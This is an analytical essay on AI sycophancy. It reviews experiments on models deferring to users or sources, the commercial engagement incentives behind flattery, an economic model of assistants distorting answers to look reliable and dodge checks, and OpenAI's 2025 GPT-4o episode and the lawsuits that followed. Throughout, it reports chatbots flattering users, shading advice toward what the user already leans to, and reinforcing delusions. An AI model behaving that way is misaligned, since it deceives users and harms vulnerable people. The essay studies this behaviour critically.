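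Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested how often models switched to an answer that somebody else endorsed. When the user endorsed it, Claude Opus 5 switched 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 switched 78%, which makes Opus 5 look far less sycophantic. But when the endorsement came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 switched only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of the questions, the endorsed answer was correct and the model's own was wrong.

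Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly. However, instructions not to be sycophantic also made individual models less willing to follow reliable sources, even though the instructions mentioned only users. The researchers also told models that an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, but this barely changed how much the user's mistake swayed them. Models may therefore defer on factual questions less to win approval than because they give too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts. Removing user ratings from the reward would not necessarily change that.

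Letting a model reason before it replies may ease the conflict. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that whether a model responds to an objection by abandoning right answers or correcting wrong ones depends on how much the model can write before answering. If it can write enough, even an objection that contains no information can prompt it to check its answer usefully.

### What satisfaction signals measure well

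User ratings are well suited to catching overcorrection, in which a model contradicts users who are right. In the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, raters tended to prefer the more agreeable answer when the user's claim was valid, so training on their choices would discourage needless contradiction. A user told that their correct code is broken can run it and mark the answer down. A developer who replaced ratings with a penalty on agreement would lose this check while making overcorrection more likely.

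Ratings also record what users know best, such as whether an explanation was clear, the tone suited their mood and the reply answered what they meant to ask. They can also track the quality of advice if the assistant is honest. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people's immediate ratings correlated with the value of their purchases when the chatbot had been trained on hindsight feedback, but not significantly when it had been trained on immediate ratings.

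A favourable rating is weak evidence that advice changed anything. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people preferred AI advice to human advice, but neither changed their behaviour in tasks with real incentives.

These strengths suggest using ratings more narrowly. A developer could discard answers that fail a fact-check and then use ratings to choose among the rest. Users would then decide which correction of the ten per cent myth is clearest or kindest, but not whether to correct it. This would work where facts can settle the matter, but there may be nothing to check in an answer about a family quarrel.

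## Engagement incentives and developers' willingness to correct sycophancy

Developers can make models less sycophantic, as several of the tests above show, but they may have a commercial reason not to. Users may return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, and return visits bring in revenue. In the *Science* paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues write that developers "lack incentives to curb sycophancy because it encourages adoption and engagement". They inferred this, as their experiments collected no data on return visits, revenue or company decisions.

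Commercial incentives can affect how long a developer leaves sycophancy uncorrected, but they aren't evidence that users' ratings are biased or that training on those ratings made a model sycophantic. A model might have learned flattery from example answers instead, and its developer could still have a financial reason not to correct the problem.

### Whether flattered users come back

The return ratings in the *Science* study were only stated intentions, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports a choice with a small stake. About 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how much to invest in a fund or send to a stranger. They discussed some of these decisions with an ordinary chatbot and others with a version instructed to help them feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward. After each conversation, they said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision,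 knowing that their answer would count for one participant in a hundred.

Participants chose the more flattering chatbot 1.5 percentage points less often than the ordinary one, and found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The difference in choices is not statistically significant by the usual standard, but it doesn't support the idea that extra flattery brings people back. The model behind the chatbot mattered more. Participants wanted to keep GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points.

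This seems to conflict with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a majority preferred an affirming chatbot to a neutral and a challenging one. But the two experiments started from different levels of flattery. In the decision study, 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary chatbot already supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the flattering version. Users may like some validation but have little desire for more. This would also fit Naveed and Fain's finding that people rated a default assistant above a candid one but no lower than two more flattering ones. The subject probably matters too, since someone deciding how to invest may care more about getting the right answer than someone describing a quarrel does.

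If demand levels off in this way, a company has little to gain by adding flattery and something to lose by removing it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* concludes that market forces are not pushing towards greater sycophancy. Even if that is right, incentives could still discourage companies from correcting the sycophancy that already exists.

Few studies track whether people keep using a chatbot after a trial ends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned participants either to talk to a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend, or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a survey said they had kept using it for at least a few days, and six were still using it. Among the word-game players, 40 of 65 had kept playing for at least a few days. The trial didn't vary how flattering the chatbot was,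 but its results suggest that using a friendly chatbot doesn't become a habit by default.

Long conversations are an even less certain sign of loyalty. Moore and colleagues found that conversations ran longer after a chatbot attributed grand significance to the user, but this was only a correlation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which tests farewells designed to stop users from leaving, points out that angry users may also stay to complain or to correct the chatbot, and predicts that such engagement would be short-lived.

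The most relevant evidence from a real product comes from the GPT-4o update of April 2025. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in A/B tests were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI later released, known internally as HH. But the reporters give no figures, and OpenAI had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory, any of which could have brought people back.

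Some users turn against flattery when they notice it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people who worked on a technical problem with a less sycophantic chatbot felt more engaged in the task and thought they had improved more. Twelve participants described chatbots in everyday life that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. But one user of the less sycophantic chatbot rated it unreliable because it had rejected a theory the user still believed. A company that made its assistant more candid might therefore lose some of the users who don't recognise their mistakes, while keeping those who do.

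### What a return visit earns

OpenAI sells subscriptions, business services and access for software developers. For most of ChatGPT's history, free users who came back more often used more computing power and paid nothing, though they might later subscribe. Advertising has changed this. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ad tests for adults in the United States on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

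OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber, so keeping one subscriber has so far been worth far more than many extra visits from free users. That could change as advertising grows. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October, and that ads were available in 89 countries.

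When OpenAI announced the tests in January, it promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could keep this promise and still select models for how often people return, since someone who opens the app for two minutes every morning counts as a daily user but spends little time in it. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable for a coding assistant, but much less so for a chatbot that tells people they were right about a family quarrel.

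OpenAI also said that during the tests it would not place ads near sensitive subjects such as mental health. Some of the conversations in which flattery can do the most harm would therefore earn no advertising revenue directly. They could still contribute indirectly, if users who felt understood came back to ask about subjects that can carry ads, such as hotels.

Anthropic has decided not to show ads in Claude. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, whereas the most useful conversation might be a short one. The company says its revenue comes from business contracts and subscriptions. This weakens the incentive to flatter, since a subscriber on a flat fee brings in no more money by sending more messages. Some incentive remains because a subscriber who dislikes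 being corrected can cancel.

Business customers should care more about accuracy. A law firm that uses an assistant to check contracts loses money if the assistant approves a partner's mistake, so the firm has a reason to pay for a model that objects to mistakes. But the employees who use the assistant may prefer one that agrees with them, and their opinions may influence whether the firm renews. Renewal rates for different versions of a model would show which effect is stronger.

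Other companies measure engagement more openly, as Meta did when it tested its chatbot characters. Public rankings can also reward flattery, even if users never come back. Visitors' votes decide the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where a high place is good publicity. Those votes leaned slightly towards inappropriate agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit, so a developer who tuned a model to please voters might gain a little by making it more agreeable, although better writing or reasoning could easily help more.

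### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

Flattery could benefit a company even if users took no pleasure in it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that gets no direct reward for agreement and wants only for its assistant to look reliable. (Xiaoyu Cheng, an economist, is not the Myra Cheng of the *Science* study.) The company advertises how well its assistant performs on certain tasks, but a user with a question about something else doesn't know whether it is as reliable on that question. The user judges this from the answer and from any check of the answer against the facts, and eventually leaves if the assistant seems worse than advertised.

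Suppose a user expects a used car to sell for $10,000, and the assistant's own best estimate is $12,000. One might think that the company would want an answer close to $10,000, but a very reliable assistant trusts its evidence more and so departs further from what users expect. An assistant that wants to pass for a reliable one should exaggerate. Cheng and Reshidi show that the company does best by choosing the reporting policy that minimises

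loss = M + D × (average chance of a check) + average of (chance of a check × distortion²) / (2v)

M measures how far the assistant's answers, taken together, differ from the pattern that a model as reliable as advertised would produce. D is the average damage a check does to the assistant's reputation even when the assistant has reported its best estimate. Distortion is the gap between that estimate and what the assistant says. v is the uncertainty, measured as a variance, that would remain after an answer from a model as reliable as advertised.

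If a model of the advertised quality would put a weight of 0.9 on its evidence and 0.1 on the user's expectation, but the real assistant can justify only 0.4 on its evidence, the formula's best policy when users never check is to multiply every departure from the user's expectation by 1.5, so the assistant says $13,000. When users check every answer, the factor falls to about 1.1 and the assistant says roughly $12,200. Checking at a constant rate reduces the exaggeration but never removes it.

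The direction can reverse if users are more likely to check surprising answers. With the same weights, D is about 1.6 in log-odds, so each check divides the user's odds that the assistant is as good as advertised by about five, even after an honest answer. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if the chance of a check rises steeply enough with surprise, the best policy is to move at least some answers towards what the user expects. In the example, the assistant might then say less than $12,000.

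If this mechanism operates in practice, a company would still have a reason to prefer sycophancy after taking user ratings out of training. Users could weaken that reason by checking welcome answers as often as unwelcome ones. Under the theory, sycophancy should also vary by subject, and disappear in subjects where an assistant is almost as reliable as advertised or knows next to nothing.

Cheng and Reshidi do not model rival companies directly. They assume that users know the company's reporting policy, and they take users' checking habits as given. They also present no evidence that any company has reasoned this way. Their theory shows that a company could profit from sycophancy without rewarding agreement, but not how much of today's sycophancy has this cause.

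### OpenAI's decisions in 2025

Engagement incentives explain a company's failure to correct sycophancy only if its managers know that a model flatters too much, could reduce the flattery, and decline because of the effect on engagement. Even if flattery is profitable, a company might instead leave it uncorrected because its staff have not detected it, or because they sincerely believe that a warmer, more supportive assistant is better for users.

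In early 2023, OpenAI began to track closely how often people used ChatGPT, and hired an audience measurement company to do it. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why it mattered whether people used their work. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

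For the April update, staff narrowed many candidate versions to the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, HH, then stood out in the A/B tests. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too prone to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In its published report, OpenAI mentioned only vaguer doubts among its testers.

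Why OpenAI released the model depends partly on how much the people who approved HH knew about its sycophancy. If they had heard only a vague complaint about tone, failure to detect the fault explains much of the decision, especially since the company's release process had no sycophancy test. If they had read the Slack discussion, they knew about the fault and gave it too little weight, though they may have sincerely believed that the reactions of many users were better evidence than the impressions of a few colleagues.

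A/B tests are also bad at revealing rare harm. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and they would raise the daily return rate if they kept coming back. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success will misjudge how some of its most troubled users are doing.

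OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH is evidence that the company was not simply unwilling to correct sycophancy, because HH had done well at bringing users back each day. However, vocal users were mocking the model in public, so keeping it would have hurt the company too. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was also sycophantic by the account of its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying".

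GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August, so a fault that Altman had acknowledged persisted for months. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report reasons unrelated to engagement. The March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Safety work also took time.

Commercial pressure is easier to see after the release of GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he said that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included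 raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

That message is close to the evidence the incentive claim needs, because it shows a senior manager treating a safer model's lack of appeal as a business problem. But it doesn't show a decision to make the model more sycophantic, or to leave a known fault in place, in order to reach the target. OpenAI's actual changes are ambiguous. It let customers choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and Altman justified a friendlier ChatGPT by saying that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. A friendlier tone needn't bring more agreement, as Isley and colleagues' rewritten verdicts show. Sycophancy scores for each personality, before and after the change, would show whether it did here.

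OpenAI also continued to offer GPT-4o after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. A report collected in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* calls GPT-4o a "fan-favorite". When OpenAI told outside developers that it would withdraw their access to the model in February 2026, it stressed that the date did not apply to ChatGPT. Keeping the model available is consistent both with respecting users' choice, out of an honest disagreement about what they need, and with an unwillingness to lose them as customers.

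On 2 December 2025, OpenAI issued another internal alert, a "code red". According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, the company postponed advertising and other sources of revenue to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. This shows that OpenAI was willing to put the product ahead of immediate income, but it is weak evidence about sycophancy, because staff could have understood an improvement to mean more accurate answers, more likeable ones, or both.

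### Reasons to correct sycophancy

OpenAI had once turned away business over the same kind of risk. In 2020, some of its researchers became worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot friends, after users described depending on them emotionally. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This history makes it harder to argue that nobody at OpenAI could have anticipated the problems of 2025.

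There is good evidence that companies are not competing to flatter users more and more. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, by sending each 60 messages in which a user leaned towards a decision. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. If engagement were steadily pushing developers towards flattery, sycophancy should have kept rising.

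The lack of a trend is weaker evidence that developers are correcting sycophancy. Every model in the comparison gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, while developers have reported large falls in sycophancy on their own tests. Both results could be correct. Developers may have trained away the kinds of sycophancy that embarrass them, such as false praise and support for delusions, but left a milder kind that users like or don't notice, in which models select arguments that suit the user. The lack of a trend would also fit a market in which companies have already settled on the amount of flattery that users prefer.

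Lawsuits have made the more extreme kinds of sycophancy more costly for developers. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits in November 2025 and dozens of private suits of various kinds by October 2026. Florida became the first state to sue, in June 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight more followed on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. These eight states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people to plan violence.

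OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. It says that it is focused on safety and has built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. But the possible penalties are large. The states are using a consumer-protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta, and a judgment of that size would equal nearly a year of ChatGPT's advertising revenue at the August rate.

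Legal risk gives companies more reason to correct some kinds of sycophancy than others. The lawsuits concern suicide, violence and delusions, where a family or a state can point to a serious injury. If a chatbot encourages someone not to apologise to their sister, that person is unlikely to sue and may never realise the advice was bad. For everyday flattery like this, a company's reputation and its staff's judgement probably matter more than the courts. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

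### Records that could separate the explanations

A company's internal records hold most of the evidence that would settle why it left a flattering model in place. The table shows what those records would contain under each explanation.

| Explanation | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|
| Failure to detect | No sycophancy scores for the versions under consideration, and no clear warning to the people who approved the release |
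| Honest disagreement | Managers who knew about the flattery and argued, with evidence about users' welfare, that people were better off with it |
| Unwillingness | A less flattering version ready for release, and a decision against it because fewer users would return |

For April 2025, the most useful records would be the dated messages from the Slack channel, a list of who had read them, and the test results for the versions that lost to HH. If one of those versions was less sycophantic and just as capable, and lost only because fewer people came back each day, that would directly support the incentive claim. For the months after the October memo, investigators would need the sycophancy scores of each new version and any instructions to change the training to meet the 5% goal. It would also help to know whether managers' pay depended on daily use.

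Some of these records may become public. *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reported in June that a coalition of states had asked the company for documents about its activities. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office accuses the company of deception about ChatGPT's safety. Such a case gives lawyers a reason to ask what the company knew when it made its public statements.

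Internal messages can show what managers believed about flattery and engagement, but not whether they were right. To find that out, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of a model that differ, as far as possible, only in sycophancy, then publish how many in each group returned, subscribed and renewed. The test would have to run for months, because users who come to resent flattery may need that long to notice it.
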